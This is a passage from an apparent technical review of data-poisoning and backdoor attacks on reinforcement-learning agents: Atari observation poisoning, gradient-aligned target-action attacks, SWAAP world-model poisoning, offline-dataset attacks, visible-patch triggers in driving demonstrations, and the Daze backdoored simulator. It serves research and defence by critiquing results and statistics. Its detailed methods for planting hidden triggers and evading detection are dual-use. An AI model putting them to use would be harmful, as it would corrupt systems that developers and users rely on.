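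Altering 20% or 40% of observations lowered the agents' scores, but the scores later recovered. At 80% or 100%, they did not recover within the experiment. The agents trained at these higher rates also played badly on unaltered frames, so the attack had damaged what they had learned. The agents that recovered played about as well on unaltered frames as they had before the attack.

*Analysis and Improvement of Adversarial Training in DQN Agents With Adversarially-Guided Exploration* (2019) found the same pattern on CartPole, a simple pole-balancing task, where agents recovered at attack levels of 20% and 40% but not at 80% or 100%. Under the heavier attacks, performance peaked briefly early in training because the replay memory still held clean experience. This benefit disappeared after about 50,000 steps, once altered records had completely overwritten the memory.

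Behzadan and Munir (2018), in *The Faults in Our π\*s*, a review of the field, attribute the recoveries to the same memory, where enough altered frames must build up before the agent can learn to cope with them. That explains why scores fall before they rise, but not why agents fail to recover at 80%. One possible reason is that each altered observation affects two transitions. If the attacker alters 40% of observations at random, 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of transitions remain clean. At 80%, only 4% do. Neither study tested a rate between 40% and 80%, so the threshold could be anywhere in that range.

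The review also describes a test in which Kos and Song attacked trained Pong agents with FGSM and, for comparison, random noise. The agents used A3C, another policy gradient method, and continued to learn during the attacks. FGSM did much more harm than random noise. Altering only every Nth frame had little effect, but computing a new alteration every tenth frame and reusing it on the frames in between did almost as much damage as computing one for every frame. An attacker therefore doesn't need fresh calculations at every step to lower an agent's general performance, although causing one chosen mistake requires more precision.

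### Fresh poison for every batch

Foley and colleagues use the agent's current parameters to apply gradient alignment to some of the states in each batch that PPO collects. Poisoning a single batch would achieve little, because PPO soon discards it and later clean data can undo its effect.

Saving the edits and applying them to similar frames in later batches wouldn't work well either. Consider the earlier Breakout transition, in which the agent moves left, *V*(*s*) is 1.80, *V*(*s′*) is 2.0 and the one-step advantage is +0.18. Suppose the attacker has edited the starting state so that raising the probability of left there also raises it in the target state. Some batches later, the value network has learned to expect more from this position, and *V*(*s*) has risen to 2.05. The advantage of the same move is now

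0 + 0.99 × 2.0 − 2.05 = −0.07.

Training now lowers the probability of left, and the same edit causes that probability to fall in the target state too, which is the opposite of what the attacker wants.

The attacker therefore has to compute new edits for every batch, fast enough not to delay training. The paper gives the number of search steps as epsilon, which would mean a single step for the weaker attack. Geiping and colleagues poisoned a fixed set of images, so they could search for much longer.

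Poisoned records last longer in deep Q-learning's replay memory, but they might stop helping the attacker well before the memory discards them, because the network changes while the records stay the same.

### One chosen state in Breakout and Seaquest

In the first set of experiments, the attacker picks one state that the agent does not encounter during training and one action for the agent to take there. Foley and colleagues compare this to a self-driving car that drives well everywhere except on one particular road.

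The Breakout target was easy because well-trained agents chose fairly evenly among the four actions in that state, which suggests that the choice hardly mattered to the game. With an epsilon of 1, the attack could make agents clearly favour any one of the four actions without lowering their overall scores. This shows that almost invisible edits can determine a choice about which the agent is indifferent, but it is weak evidence about whether they can change choices that matter.

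Seaquest was a harder test because clean agents chose "up-right-fire" (move diagonally while shooting) 72% of the time in the target state, and almost never chose three of the four actions the attacker tried to induce. The table gives the probability of the induced action in the target state, and the average score per episode compared with the clean agents' 1,696. Each result for poisoned agents is an average over ten agents.

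| Induced action | Probability, clean | Probability, epsilon 1 | Score, epsilon 1 | Probability, epsilon 8 | Score, epsilon 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.10% | 77.4% | 1,126 (−34%) | 92.5% | 948 (−44%) |
| Down | 0.05% | 30.1% | 951 (−44%) | 65.6% | 858 (−49%) |
| Up-right | 6.1% | 76.3% | 1,979 (+17%) | 88.0% | 2,139 (+26%) |
| Down-left | 0.04% | 78.6% | 927 (−45%) | 85.3% | 842 (−50%) |

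The attack clearly worked in the target state. Even in its weakest result, it raised the probability of moving down from 0.05% to 30%. In that case, the probability of the agents' usual action fell from 72% to 13%, but about half of their choices went to actions that neither the attacker nor the clean agents favoured. It seems easier to stop agents from taking their usual action than to make them take the one the attacker chose.

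Raising epsilon from 1 to 8 helped most where the weaker attack had worked poorly. The probability of moving down rose by 35 percentage points, compared with 7 to 15 points for the other actions.

The scores suggest that the attacked agents played worse even outside the target state. At epsilon 8, three of the four groups lost 44% to 50% of the clean score, and at epsilon 1 the same three lost 34% to 45%. The agents did not encounter the target state during training, so mistakes in that one state are unlikely to have caused the loss.

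The more likely cause seems to be that the induced action spread to similar-looking states. General damage from the edits is also possible, but the agents taught to move up-right scored *higher* than the clean agents despite being poisoned at the same rate and with the same epsilon. Up-right is close to what clean agents already do, so overusing it might barely affect the score, whereas drifting down or left could lower it substantially. Foley and colleagues offer a similar explanation for why the up-right agents kept their scores. The table doesn't include the agents' actions in neighbouring states, which would have tested this explanation directly.

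It would also have helped if Foley and colleagues had compared their edits with random ones of the same size. That comparison is hardly necessary to show that the attack induced the chosen action, since random noise is very unlikely to raise one chosen action from 0.1% to 77% on average across ten agents. But it is necessary for interpreting the lower scores, because random edits to the same share of the data might also disrupt training. Kos and Song's comparison on Pong suggests that random changes are much less harmful, but they tested a different learner and measured only general performance.

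Ten agents per row is a reasonable sample for such large changes in probability. It is less convincing for the scores, because reinforcement learning runs vary widely and the paper gives averages without any measure of spread. The paper also doesn't give the number of agents behind the clean baseline score of 1,696. The 17% and 26% gains could be due to chance. The losses are more believable, since scores fell in all six results for left, down and down-left.

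The experiments also used only one target state in each game. Attacks on image classifiers vary greatly in success from one target to another, and two states are too few to estimate how often this attack would succeed. Foley and colleagues didn't measure how much harm the induced mistake did. They describe the misbehaviour as catastrophic, but a single wrong move in an Atari game may do no harm if the agent corrects it on the next step.

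### A watermark on any state

In the second set of experiments, the cue is a translucent pattern of vertical lines covering a quarter of the screen. The attacker wants the agent to take a chosen action whenever the pattern appears, regardless of the game state. Foley and colleagues compare the pattern to a billboard that someone could put up beside any road. This kind of cue is potentially more dangerous than a single target state because the attacker can keep it in view for many steps, causing a series of wrong moves.

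The Breakout experiments poisoned 5% of the data with an epsilon of 8 and tested the trained agents on 1,024 arbitrary states with the watermark added. Each row is an average over four agents.

| Induced action | Probability with watermark | Score without poisoned behaviour being triggered |
|---|---|---|
| Stay put | 98.2% | 236 |
| Start the game | 98.1% | 234 |
| Move right | 97.2% | 206 |
| Move left | 99.5% | 192 |

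This is the most convincing result in the paper because the test covers many states instead of one, and all four actions exceed 97%. Foley and colleagues describe the drops in score as minor, but the agents taught to move left scored about a fifth less than those taught to stay put. With four agents per row, it is hard to tell whether the action or chance caused the difference.

The watermark also worked on Seaquest, though the attack was larger and the score fell more. The loss grew as the induced action became less like up-right-fire, which supports the idea that the taught behaviour carries over into ordinary play. The agents could still play reasonably well when the watermark was absent.

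These attacks succeeded, whereas agents in earlier experiments recovered when an attacker altered 20% or even 40% of their observations. One possible reason is that the earlier agents acted on the altered frames and received the true score, so they could learn which actions worked. Foley and colleagues' agents never met the target state in training, so they could not learn from a lost life or missed ball that the induced action was a mistake. Nobody has tested this explanation, and the studies also used different learners.

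### How small the poisoned fraction was

The Seaquest target-state attacks poisoned 25% of the training data at both values of epsilon, although Foley and colleagues conclude that their attacks needed changes to only "a very small fraction" of it. The Breakout watermark attack poisoned a smaller share, 5%. The researchers call the attack on the Breakout target state "very small", but their discussion of it doesn't give a percentage.

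The Seaquest rate is 1,000 times the 0.025% that Kiourti and colleagues needed for TrojDRL, although TrojDRL also changed the rewards. "Minuscule" fairly describes the change to each pixel in the Atari experiments, but not the number of states changed on Seaquest.

The claim that an onlooker would struggle to notice the attack also depends on the pixel changes being small. Foley and colleagues print clean and edited frames side by side, and the differences are very hard to see. They did not test whether people or a detection program could find the edited frames. An operator who knew the normal Seaquest score might notice that it had halved.

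### Why a replica helped in 2017 but not in 2022

Foley and colleagues also tried their attack without access to the victim's parameters. They computed the edits on a separate Breakout agent and used them to poison all of the victim's training data, with an epsilon of 8. The attack failed for every action. The agent meant to stay put tried to start the game, the one meant to start the game moved left, the one meant to move right stayed put, and the one meant to move left moved right, each with a probability of 100%.

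These numbers are odd because clean agents divided their choices fairly evenly in the Breakout target state. The poison may have made the agents' choices more extreme without steering them toward the intended action. The agents may also have stopped playing properly, since the reported results do not include scores that would rule this out. If each agent had settled on one of the four actions at random, all four attempts would have missed about 32% of the time (0.75⁴). The test therefore rules out a reliable attack, but not a weak steering effect.

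Foley and colleagues hypothesize two reasons for the failure. The separate agent may have been at a different stage of training from the victim, and the two probably began with different random parameters. They propose computing the edits on several agents at once, so that the poison doesn't depend on the details of any one agent.

Different starting parameters can't be the whole explanation. Geiping and colleagues' poisoned images worked on newly trained classifiers with their own random starting points, although success fell sharply when the victim had a different type of network. But their images stayed in the training set throughout, so they had many chances to take effect. A PPO agent trains on poisoned data for only a few passes, and a mismatch during those passes may be enough to make the poison fail. This is a conjecture, but it would make the stage of training more important for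 PPO than for a classifier.

Behzadan and Munir's replica learned from the victim's own experience as the victim trained, and the second network in their transfer test had a similar design and the same stored data. Both conditions should make two networks respond alike. The 2018 review gives some indirect support for this. On three Atari games, agents that explored by adding adaptive noise to their parameters (an approach called NoisyNet) instead of sometimes taking random actions resisted black-box attacks during training better than ordinary agents. Behzadan and Munir attribute this partly to alterations transferring less well between such networks.

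The two attacks also have different requirements for transfer. In the Pong attack, an altered frame only has to change which action has the highest value in the victim's network. In gradient alignment, training on the altered frame has to change the network's parameters in a way that affects its behaviour in another state, the target. Two networks could give the same action the highest value in a frame, yet training on that frame could change their behaviour in the target state differently. This may be the main reason the results differ, though neither study tested it.

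Finally, the studies counted success differently. The 70% figure includes any alteration that affected the second network at all, and the Pong attacker's overall aim was a low score, which many kinds of mistake would produce. Foley and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the agent took the chosen action in the chosen state. By the looser standard, agents that went from choosing evenly among actions to choosing one action 100% of the time might also count as affected. Running gradient alignment on a replica trained on the victim's own batches would help to separate these explanations.

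### Later work on online attacks

Like the Pong experiment, follow-up studies with other games and other learners have found that altered observations can damage an agent as it learns. Much of this evidence comes from Behzadan and Munir themselves. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of Foley and colleagues' experiments, or a version that works without access to the victim's parameters.

Later attacks on online learners have mostly changed more than the states. The inception attack by Rathbun and colleagues, which also falsifies recorded actions, achieved a 100% success rate in several environments. Li, Zhang and Wu (2024), in *Online Poisoning Attack Against Reinforcement Learning under Black-box Environments*, alter both rewards and next states. They call their attack black-box because the attacker doesn't know how the environment behaves, and they class the attack by Foley and colleagues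 as white-box. Their attacker sometimes replaces the true next state with another that the same action could have produced. For example, suppose moving right succeeds 80% of the time and otherwise leaves the agent where it was. If the attacker replaces half of the outcomes with an even random choice between the two, the move appears to succeed only 65% of the time. Each false record is plausible by itself, but it replaces one outcome with another rather than slightly altering an image. Li, Zhang and Wu tested the method only in a maze.

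Foley and colleagues also proposed an experiment in MuJoCo, a physics simulator in which agents learn to walk. The attacker would try to make an agent fall over in one chosen state and walk normally everywhere else. The experiment would test whether small edits are indeed much weaker when the state is a short list of numbers.

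## Experiments on stored datasets and learned world models

An attacker who poisons a live PPO run has to compute new edits for every batch, and PPO discards each batch after a few passes. With a stored dataset, the attacker can spend as long as needed searching for edits and make them once, and they remain in the data throughout training. In the main world-model experiments described below, the learner goes over each altered record at least 100 times.

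An online agent's actions may also reveal errors in what it has learned. As Zhao and colleagues point out, an offline agent gets no such feedback while it trains. The safeguards in offline learning methods address a different problem. Conservative Q-learning (CQL), the victim in many of these studies, lowers the estimated value of actions that the dataset doesn't cover, but it still treats the records themselves as accurate.

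In *Offline Reward Perturbation Boosts Distributional Shift in Online RL*, Yu, Kang and Zhang (2024) changed stored rewards for agents that learn offline and then online. Offline training looked normal, and the harm appeared during the online stage.

But the offline attacker's edits must work throughout training, and the attacker may not know which learning method the victim will use. *COPA* (2022), a study of provable defences, called poisoning without that knowledge an open problem. Later attacks have made progress, though mostly by making visible changes or altering actions as well as states.

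### How SWAAP misleads a planner

SWAAP, the attack by Hu and colleagues, changes a world model's predictions so that the agent's planner makes bad decisions. Most of the experiments use TD-MPC2, a world-model agent whose encoder compresses each observation into a *latent state* of 512 numbers. At every time step, the planner uses the model to predict where each of 512 three-step action sequences would lead. It refines these candidates over six rounds, carries out the first action of the best one, and plans again.

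Small prediction errors can add up under this procedure. Suppose a walking robot can take a steady step with a true value of 5.0 or a lunge with a true value of 3.0. If the model's errors add 0.7 to the lunge's estimated value at each of the three predicted steps, the planner calculates 3.0 + 3 × 0.7 = 5.1 for the lunge and chooses it over the steady step.

In the first stage of the attack, the attacker searches for a model that causes such mistakes while remaining close to the truth. With *ψ* for the model's parameters and *P* for the true environment, the attacker minimises

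J(*P*, θ\*(*ψ*)) + λ L(*P*_ψ, *P*).

Here θ\*(*ψ*) is the policy that would work best if the false model were true, J is this policy's return in the real environment, and L is the false model's prediction error. The weight λ sets how much the attacker prioritizes keeping this error low.

To run this search, the attacker needs to know how the return changes with the model's parameters. Hu and colleagues derive a formula for this, which for a model that assigns probabilities to next states is the expected value of

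Σ γ^t (*r* + γ *V*(*s′*)) ∇ log *P*_ψ(*s′* | *s*, *a*).

It has the same form as a policy gradient, but uses the model's probability of the next state instead of the policy's probability of the action. The attacker alternates between letting a policy adapt to the current false model and making the model more harmful. The search takes one to two hours on a single GPU. The attacker then picks a saved model, ideally one with a low return and a low prediction error.

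The attacker can't install this model in the robot, so the second stage uses poisoned data to push the victim's own model toward it. The attacker ranks the recorded transitions by how far their next states are from the false model's predictions, and selects the 10% with the largest gap. Gradient matching then adjusts those next states so that ordinary fine-tuning moves the victim's parameters toward the false model. The attacker minimises

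(1 − α)(1 − cosine) + α Σ (size of edit − size of the clean model's own error)².

The stealth weight α sets the balance between attack strength and concealment. If the clean model's prediction for a transition is off by 0.30, an edit of size 0.30 has no penalty, while edits of 0.10 and 0.50 both have a penalty of 0.04. SWAAP's penalty therefore favors edits close in size to the model's error over the smallest possible edits. The main experiments set no hard limit on edit size, so they have no equivalent of epsilon.

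The attack edits latent states rather than the robot's sensor readings. If the developer stores raw readings, the attacker has to find false readings that the encoder would turn into the desired latent state. Hu and colleagues argue that this is possible in principle, but they don't test it in their main results.

### What SWAAP did to the agents' returns

The victims started from world models trained on a million clean transitions. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned these models on 5,000 more transitions, 500 of which they had altered, and repeated each experiment with ten random seeds. The attacker had white-box access to the model and also had 50,000 clean transitions for reference.

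The table shows six of the twelve tasks. The random-change control also uses gradient matching, but it replaces the harmful model with a random target, made by multiplying each number in the true next state by a random factor between 0.7 and 1.3. The last column shows the results when the attackers installed the harmful model directly.

| Task | Clean | Random-change control | SWAAP | Model installed directly |
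|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid-walk | 868 ± 15 | 826 ± 26 | 775 ± 50 | 307 ± 87 |
| Dog-run | 637 ± 9 | 607 ± 22 | 478 ± 26 | 270 ± 28 |
| Cheetah-run | 838 ± 11 | 830 ± 23 | 806 ± 6 | 389 ± 39 |
| Soccer (robot arm) | 1,724 ± 9 | 1,711 ± 26 | 1,479 ± 96 | 1,555 ± 102 |
| Push (robot arm) | 1,784 ± 13 | 1,476 ± 142 | 1,641 ± 80 | 1,464 ± 154 |
| Stack-cube (robot arm) | 170 ± 16 | 137 ± 13 | 141 ± 18 | 106 ± 23 |

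Most of these losses are modest. The largest was 25%, in dog-run. Humanoid-walk lost 11%, and six of the twelve tasks lost less than that. An operator might well attribute a drop of that size to imperfect fine-tuning, so the small losses make the attack harder to notice, but they also limit the harm.

The control shows how much of the loss came from choosing a harmful target. On dog-run, the agent lost 159 points under SWAAP and only 30 with the random target. On push, the random target did more damage than SWAAP, and on stack-cube it did about the same. On pen-twirling and reaching, the differences are small compared with the variation between seeds. The first stage therefore helps on the walking and running tasks, but it isn't reliably better than a random target on the others.

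The returns above come from a cautious setting. For humanoid-walk, the stealth weight was 0.99. Lowering it to 0.9, the value for most other tasks, reduced the return to 521. That result varied by ±332 between test episodes, so the agent probably still walked well in some of them. At this setting, Hu and colleagues also varied the poisoning rate:

| Poisoning rate | 0% | 1% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
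|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid-walk return | 866 | 844 | 739 | 521 | 317 | 242 |

At 1%, the attack had almost no effect. Severe damage required the attacker to control a large share of the fine-tuning data, although 500 transitions are few compared with the million in the original training set.

The return was lower with the larger dataset, even though a smaller share of its transitions had been altered. It was 679 with 500 of 25,000 transitions altered (2%) and 739 with 250 of 5,000 altered (5%). The number of altered transitions may therefore matter as well as their share, but both returns vary too much between episodes to be sure.

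Planning further ahead made the agent much more vulnerable. With 1,024 candidate sequences, the attack reduced the humanoid-walk return from 875 to 656 at a three-step horizon and from 812 to 87 at a six-step horizon. Each predicted step starts from the previous prediction, so errors can grow more over a longer plan. Hu and colleagues describe the attack as slightly less effective at longer horizons, but that is true only in settings where the clean agent could barely walk. Each figure is an average over only ten episodes, but the drop at six steps is too large to dismiss.

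Hu and colleagues also tried copying the harmful model's predictions into the selected records without gradient matching. This gave a humanoid-walk return of 727, compared with 521 for the full attack.

### Consistent recordings and a less informed attacker

In SWAAP's trajectory-consistent variant, the attacker writes each false state into both neighbouring transitions that contain it, which avoids a mismatch that could reveal the attack. The variant also adds a term to the gradient-matching objective that favours false states from which the model can still predict the next recorded state.

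This constraint weakens the attack. On humanoid-walk, with 5% of transitions selected, the return was 784 ± 19, about 10% below the clean agents' 868. In the separate test above, the main version reduced the return to 739 at the same nominal rate. The 5% understates the poisoning rate as usually defined, because each selected state appears in two transitions and the attacker therefore alters up to 10% of the records.

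In the gray-box test, the attacker does not know the victim's parameters. Hu and colleagues made the poisoned data with a world model trained only on the soccer task, then used that data to fine-tune a different model trained on many tasks. Because the two models had different encoders, they had to alter raw observations instead of latent states. The victim's return fell from 1,380 to 1,115 on soccer and from 1,290 to 1,064 on push, a task the attacker's model had not been trained on.

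These drops of 18% to 19% are weak evidence, though they are encouraging for an attacker, especially since Foley and colleagues' poison failed when they made it on a separate agent. Returns varied between episodes by 382 to 692 points, more than the drops, and the experiment had no control with random changes. The stealth weight was only 0.1, which allows much more conspicuous edits than the main experiments do.

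In another preliminary test, the researchers attacked DINO-WM, a world model that plans from camera images. Altering 15% of its fine-tuning data lowered its success rate from 92% to 77% on a task that requires pushing a block into position.

All of these tests measure general damage. Hu and colleagues did not try to make an agent take a chosen action in a chosen state, and they list this as a limitation.

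### Changes in proportion to the value error

SWAAP's attacker selects transitions by their distance from a false model's predictions. An attacker of a value-based learner can instead select them by their *temporal-difference error*, or TD error, which is the gap between a transition's learning target and the current estimate:

δ = *r* + γ max *Q*(*s′*, *a′*) − *Q*(*s*, *a*).

For the Breakout transition in the earlier examples, the error was 1.98 − 1.80 = 0.18. *Optimal Perturbation Budget Allocation for Data Poisoning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Qiu, Zhao and Li, 2025) proposes making each change proportional to this error.

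Their argument starts from *influence functions*, a statistical tool for estimating how a trained model would change if one record counted slightly more. The estimated change in the parameters is −*H*⁻¹∇L, where *H* describes the curvature of the training loss and L is the loss on that record. For a squared TD error, the gradient ∇L is −δ∇*Q*(*s*, *a*). Leaving out *H*, which is too expensive to compute for a large network, the record's influence has a size proportional to

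|δ| × ‖∇*Q*(*s*, *a*)‖.

Qiu and colleagues then drop the second factor on the grounds that it "varies smoothly", but a quantity can vary smoothly and still be ten times larger in one part of the dataset than in another. The TD error alone would rank the records correctly only if the second factor were nearly constant and the curvature affected all records alike.

Giving a record more weight is also different from changing its contents. Increasing the weight of a record with a TD error of zero has no influence, because its gradient is zero. But if the attacker edits the record's state, the error may no longer be zero, and the record will then change the parameters. The TD error is a sensible guide to which records matter, but the derivation doesn't prove that it is the best one.

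The attacker chooses the size ε_i of the change to each record *i* to maximise Σ|δ_i|ε_i, while keeping Σε_i² within a fixed total. The solution makes each ε_i proportional to |δ_i|, the size of the record's TD error. For example, suppose three records have TD errors of 0.1, 0.2 and 2.0, and the squared changes may add up to at most 1. Equal changes would each have size 0.58, giving an objective of 1.33. Proportional changes would have sizes 0.05, 0.10 and 0.99, giving an objective of 2.01.

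This example also shows how the attack can become easier to detect. The total budget is the same, but the largest single change is 1.7 times as big as before, and the formula doesn't limit its size. Most records stay almost clean, which may help the attack pass tests that look at the whole dataset, but someone inspecting the records with the largest changes would be more likely to notice something. Qiu and colleagues claim that the attack evades detection, but they don't report testing it against any detector.

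They tested it on recordings of Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, and averaged returns over five seeds. They compared it with random noise, gradient-guided changes to randomly chosen records, and a "local greedy" attack that makes fixed-size changes to the records with the highest TD errors. IQL, another offline learner, avoids estimating the value of actions missing from the data.

| Learner | Budget pair | Clean | Random noise | Random records, guided changes | Local greedy | Proportional changes |
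|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | 0.01, 0.5 | 3,718 | 3,152 | 2,129 | 929 | 681 |
| CQL | 0.015, 0.33 | 3,718 | 3,325 | 2,658 | 859 | 924 |
| CQL | 0.1, 0.05 | 3,718 | 3,595 | 3,412 | 2,987 | 2,693 |
| IQL | 0.01, 0.5 | 1,779 | 1,746 | 1,587 | 1,291 | 1,197 |
| IQL | 0.1, 0.05 | 1,779 | 1,743 | 1,564 | 1,715 | 1,527 |

Qiu and colleagues do not explain the budget pairs in their text. The two numbers multiply to about 0.005 in every row, so they are probably the share of records changed and the size of the change. The order isn't certain, but the results fit better if the first number is the share. The first pair would then mean changing 1% of the records by 0.5, and the last would mean changing 10% by 0.05. The sum of squared changes would be ten times larger for the first pair, which would help explain why it does so much more damage. If the order were reversed, the most damaging attack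 would have the smallest sum.

If this reading is right, the rows don't have equal budgets by the paper's own measure, so the fall from 2,693 to 681 can't show that concentrating the changes is more efficient. Comparisons within a row are fairer, and in most rows the proportional rule does moderately better. Local greedy does better in one row, despite the paper's claim that the new method did best in every configuration.

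Choosing the right records mattered much more for CQL than for IQL. With the last budget pair, guided changes to random records hurt IQL more than local greedy did. This may be because IQL doesn't take the highest estimate over all possible next actions, so an attacker can't inflate a target just by raising the estimate for an action missing from the data. Nobody has tested this explanation.

Qiu and colleagues also never state whether they changed only the states or the actions, rewards or next states too. Their formula for the attack shows a change to the state followed by an ellipsis, and it takes the gradient with respect to the whole record. Their results are evidence that offline learners are fragile, but they can't establish what an attacker could do by changing states alone.

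### A visible patch in driving demonstrations

In *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies*, Kalra, Datta and colleagues (2025) changed only images. *Behavioural cloning* trains a network to copy recorded demonstrations by predicting the demonstrator's action from each observation, as a classifier predicts a label. It does not use rewards.

The demonstrations came from a PPO agent driving around a simulated racetrack with five actions: gas, brake, left, right and do nothing. Kalra and colleagues added a 3-by-3 red square to the top-left corner of some frames in which the agent had pressed the gas. They left the recorded actions unchanged. The network learned to associate the square with the gas, so an attacker could later make the car accelerate by adding the square to the live image.

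Policies trained with 5% of the gas frames poisoned, or 2.31% of the whole dataset, chose gas 96% of the time when the square was present, compared with 31% for policies trained on clean data. The poisoned policies averaged a reward of 839 in ordinary driving, almost the same as the clean policies' 841.

The square changes 27 of the 27,648 numbers in each image but is plainly visible. Foley and colleagues instead allowed tiny changes across the whole image. Kalra and colleagues also tried less obvious patches. A square of fixed random noise achieved 80% control. In a separate comparison, a patch that raised each colour value by 40 achieved 88%, against 98% for the red square. That faint tint covers only nine pixels, but it changes each colour value by five times as much as an epsilon-8 change.

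The attacker needed access to the dataset but not to the model. The attack probably works without the model because almost any image network can learn to associate a fixed pattern with a particular action. Gradient-aligned edits depend on how one particular network responds to many tiny changes, so they are harder to transfer to an unknown model than visible patterns are. Visible patterns, however, are easier for a person to find.

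Poisoning more frames did not always make the attack better. Average reward stayed fairly stable until the attacker had marked 70% to 80% of the gas frames, and collapsed at 100%. Kalra and colleagues suggest that training became unstable. A simpler possible explanation is that if every gas frame has a red square, the network can learn to press the gas only when a frame has one, and the car won't accelerate in normal driving.

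They also tested when to show the trigger, using it for at most 100 time steps. Showing the red square at random times lowered the average reward only from 833 to 795, since an unnecessary burst of gas on a straight road does little harm. Showing it only when the policy was nearly certain to choose an action other than gas, such as a left turn in a sharp bend, lowered the average reward to −4,732. With the noise patch, this timing lowered it from 858 to 577. To time the trigger this way, an attacker must be able to read the policy's action probabilities and alter the live image, as well as poison the dataset.

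### Removing rare behaviour from the data

*Collapsing Sequence-Level Data-Policy Coverage via Poisoning Attack in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou, Man and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that damages the parts of a dataset showing unusual behaviour, such as the few turns in a recording of mostly straight driving, without using triggers or a false model. An agent has little data on these situations, so losing some of it could do disproportionate harm.

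The attack has four steps:

1. Group similar state-action pairs into a small number of clusters (eight for Walker2d).
2. Take short sequences, usually of five time steps, and merge repeated clusters. The sequence 3, 3, 7, 7, 2 becomes the pattern 3–7–2.
3. Count the patterns and select the rarest.
4. Make small changes to the states *and actions* in those sequences, so that they turn into the most common pattern within reach.

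Merging repeats made a large difference. Without it, the attack reduced CQL's return on Walker2d from 3,132 to 971, and with it, to 438.

Each change had to stay below 5% of the largest number in the state or action. This limit is loose for small readings. If the largest reading in a state is 4.0, every reading may change by almost 0.2, so a joint angle of 0.1 could switch sign.

The theory behind the attack uses a measure of *coverage*, or how well the dataset represents what the trained policy will do. Let *C* be the largest ratio between how often the policy visits a state-action pair and how often that pair appears in the data. Over a sequence of *l* steps, this ratio can be as large as *C*^*l*. If *C* is 2, for example, the ratio could reach 32 over five steps. The upper bound on the error in the agent's value estimates rises in proportion to this ratio.

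A higher upper bound doesn't mean the actual error is higher, though. The definition also counts only sequences that appear in the data, so if the attacker removes a rare sequence completely, it drops out of the calculation and the ratio may fall. The theory gives a reason to target rare sequences, but it doesn't predict how much damage the attack will do.

Altering 1% of the data lowered returns by an average of 83% across four learners and four tasks, three with simulated robots and one with a simulated car. When the attackers formed the clusters from features learned by their own agent, the average loss was 90%. Returns fell about as much for behavioural cloning as for the value-based learners. An attacker with access to only 1% of the Walker2d records still reduced CQL's return to 952.

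These effects are much larger than SWAAP's at the same rate, but they deserve some caution. Zhou and colleagues list a single random seed for each environment, so each figure may describe one trained agent tested over 50 episodes. Changing randomly chosen sequences did less damage than the attack, and so did deleting the rare sequences altogether. The second result suggests that the damage comes partly from the altered records themselves, and not only from the loss of useful examples. The attack changes states and actions together, so these results don't show how much damage changing the states alone would have caused.

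### How the four attacks compare

Foley and colleagues made Atari agents take a chosen action by making nearly invisible changes to training states alone. None of these studies repeats that result on a stored dataset. Kalra and colleagues come closest, but their patches are visible. SWAAP also changes only states, but it is designed to cause general damage rather than a chosen action.

| Attack | Fields changed | Size of change | Poisoning rate | Knowledge needed | Effect | Goal |
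|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWAAP (Hu and colleagues) | Next state, in latent form | Near the model's usual prediction error | 10% of fine-tuning data | Model's design, starting parameters and training objective; clean reference data | Returns 4% to 25% lower | General damage |
| Proportional changes (Qiu and colleagues) | State, possibly others | Proportional to TD error, with no limit per record | Probably 1% to 10% | Dataset and a trained value network | CQL return on Walker2d 28% to 82% lower | General damage |
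| Patch on demonstrations (Kalra and colleagues) | State | Visible 3-by-3 patch | 2.31% | Dataset only | Gas chosen in 96% of frames with the red patch | Chosen action |
| Removal of rare patterns (Zhou and colleagues) | State and action | Under 5% of the largest number in each | 1% | Dataset; a trained agent for the stronger version | Returns 83% to 90% lower on average | General damage |

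## Evidence from simulators, physical robots and reported incidents

Two studies from 2026 trained poisoned reinforcement learning agents in simulation and then ran them on physical robots. In both, the robots misbehaved as the attackers intended, but the triggers were plainly visible and neither attack changed only states.

### Daze, an attack through the simulator

Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, consider a developer who releases a robot simulator with a hidden backdoor. Many simulators take an action and return the next state, and the user's own code computes the reward. The developer therefore can't read or change rewards, and doesn't know what task the user will train an agent for. The attack, called Daze, relies on random actions being a bad strategy in nearly every task.

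The altered simulator works normally most of the time. On a small share of steps, it adds a trigger to the state it returns. What happens next depends on the agent's choice:

- If the agent picks the attacker's target action, the simulator returns the same state without the trigger, and the agent chooses again. Nothing in the game has moved.
- If the agent picks anything else, the simulator discards its choices and carries out random actions for several steps. It marks the states during this spell with a second pattern, such as noise.

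Suppose the target action in Breakout is to stay put. Good play from the current position gives a return of 2.0, and eight random paddle moves would reduce this to 1.7. With the trigger on screen, staying put is worth 0 + 0.99 × 2.0 = 1.98, because the agent loses one step and then plays on. Moving left is worth 1.7, so the agent learns to stay put whenever the trigger appears. In the real game, the paddle then stays still and may miss the ball.

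When actions are continuous, the spell of random steps gets longer the further the agent's action is from the target. At the usual setting, a distance of 0.5 leads to four random steps and a distance of 1.5 leads to twelve.

Rathbun and colleagues prove that any policy that is optimal in the altered simulator always takes the target action when the trigger is present and is optimal in the honest simulator when the trigger is absent. The proofs assume that acting uniformly at random in any state is worse than some alternative. This assumption fails where all actions are equally good, but the attack should still work if random moves do harm a few steps later. A bigger limitation is that deep reinforcement learning rarely finds an optimal policy, so the theorems don't guarantee success in practice.

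Unlike state-only poisoning, Daze also changes which action the simulator carries out. A record might pair the action "left" with a next state that came from a random move to the right. The reward is correct for the move that took place but not for the recorded one. Someone who replayed the recorded actions in an untampered copy of the simulator would get different results.

The table shows how often PPO agents took the target action when they saw the trigger, averaged over five training runs. The trigger appeared on 1% of training steps in the first three tasks, which use simulated robots, and on 0.3% in the two Atari games.

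| Task | Daze | TrojDRL | SleeperNets | Score, Daze | Score, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half Cheetah | 92.4% | 20.3% | 3.3% | 1,628 | 1,736 |
| Hopper | 94.1% | 25.6% | 7.5% | 2,322 | 2,085 |
| Reacher | 98.5% | 65.5% | 0.0% | −5.1 | −5.4 |
| Q\*bert | 99.3% | 88.2% | 100% | 18,052 | 17,322 |
| Breakout | 97.6% | 98.5% | 100% | 466 | 477 |

Daze nearly matches the attacks that rewrite rewards on Atari and easily beats them on the robot tasks. The robot comparison somewhat overstates Daze's advantage, because Rathbun and colleagues had to adapt the other two attacks to continuous actions themselves. The trigger in those tasks was also an extra number at the end of the state, which is about as easy for an agent to detect as a trigger can be.

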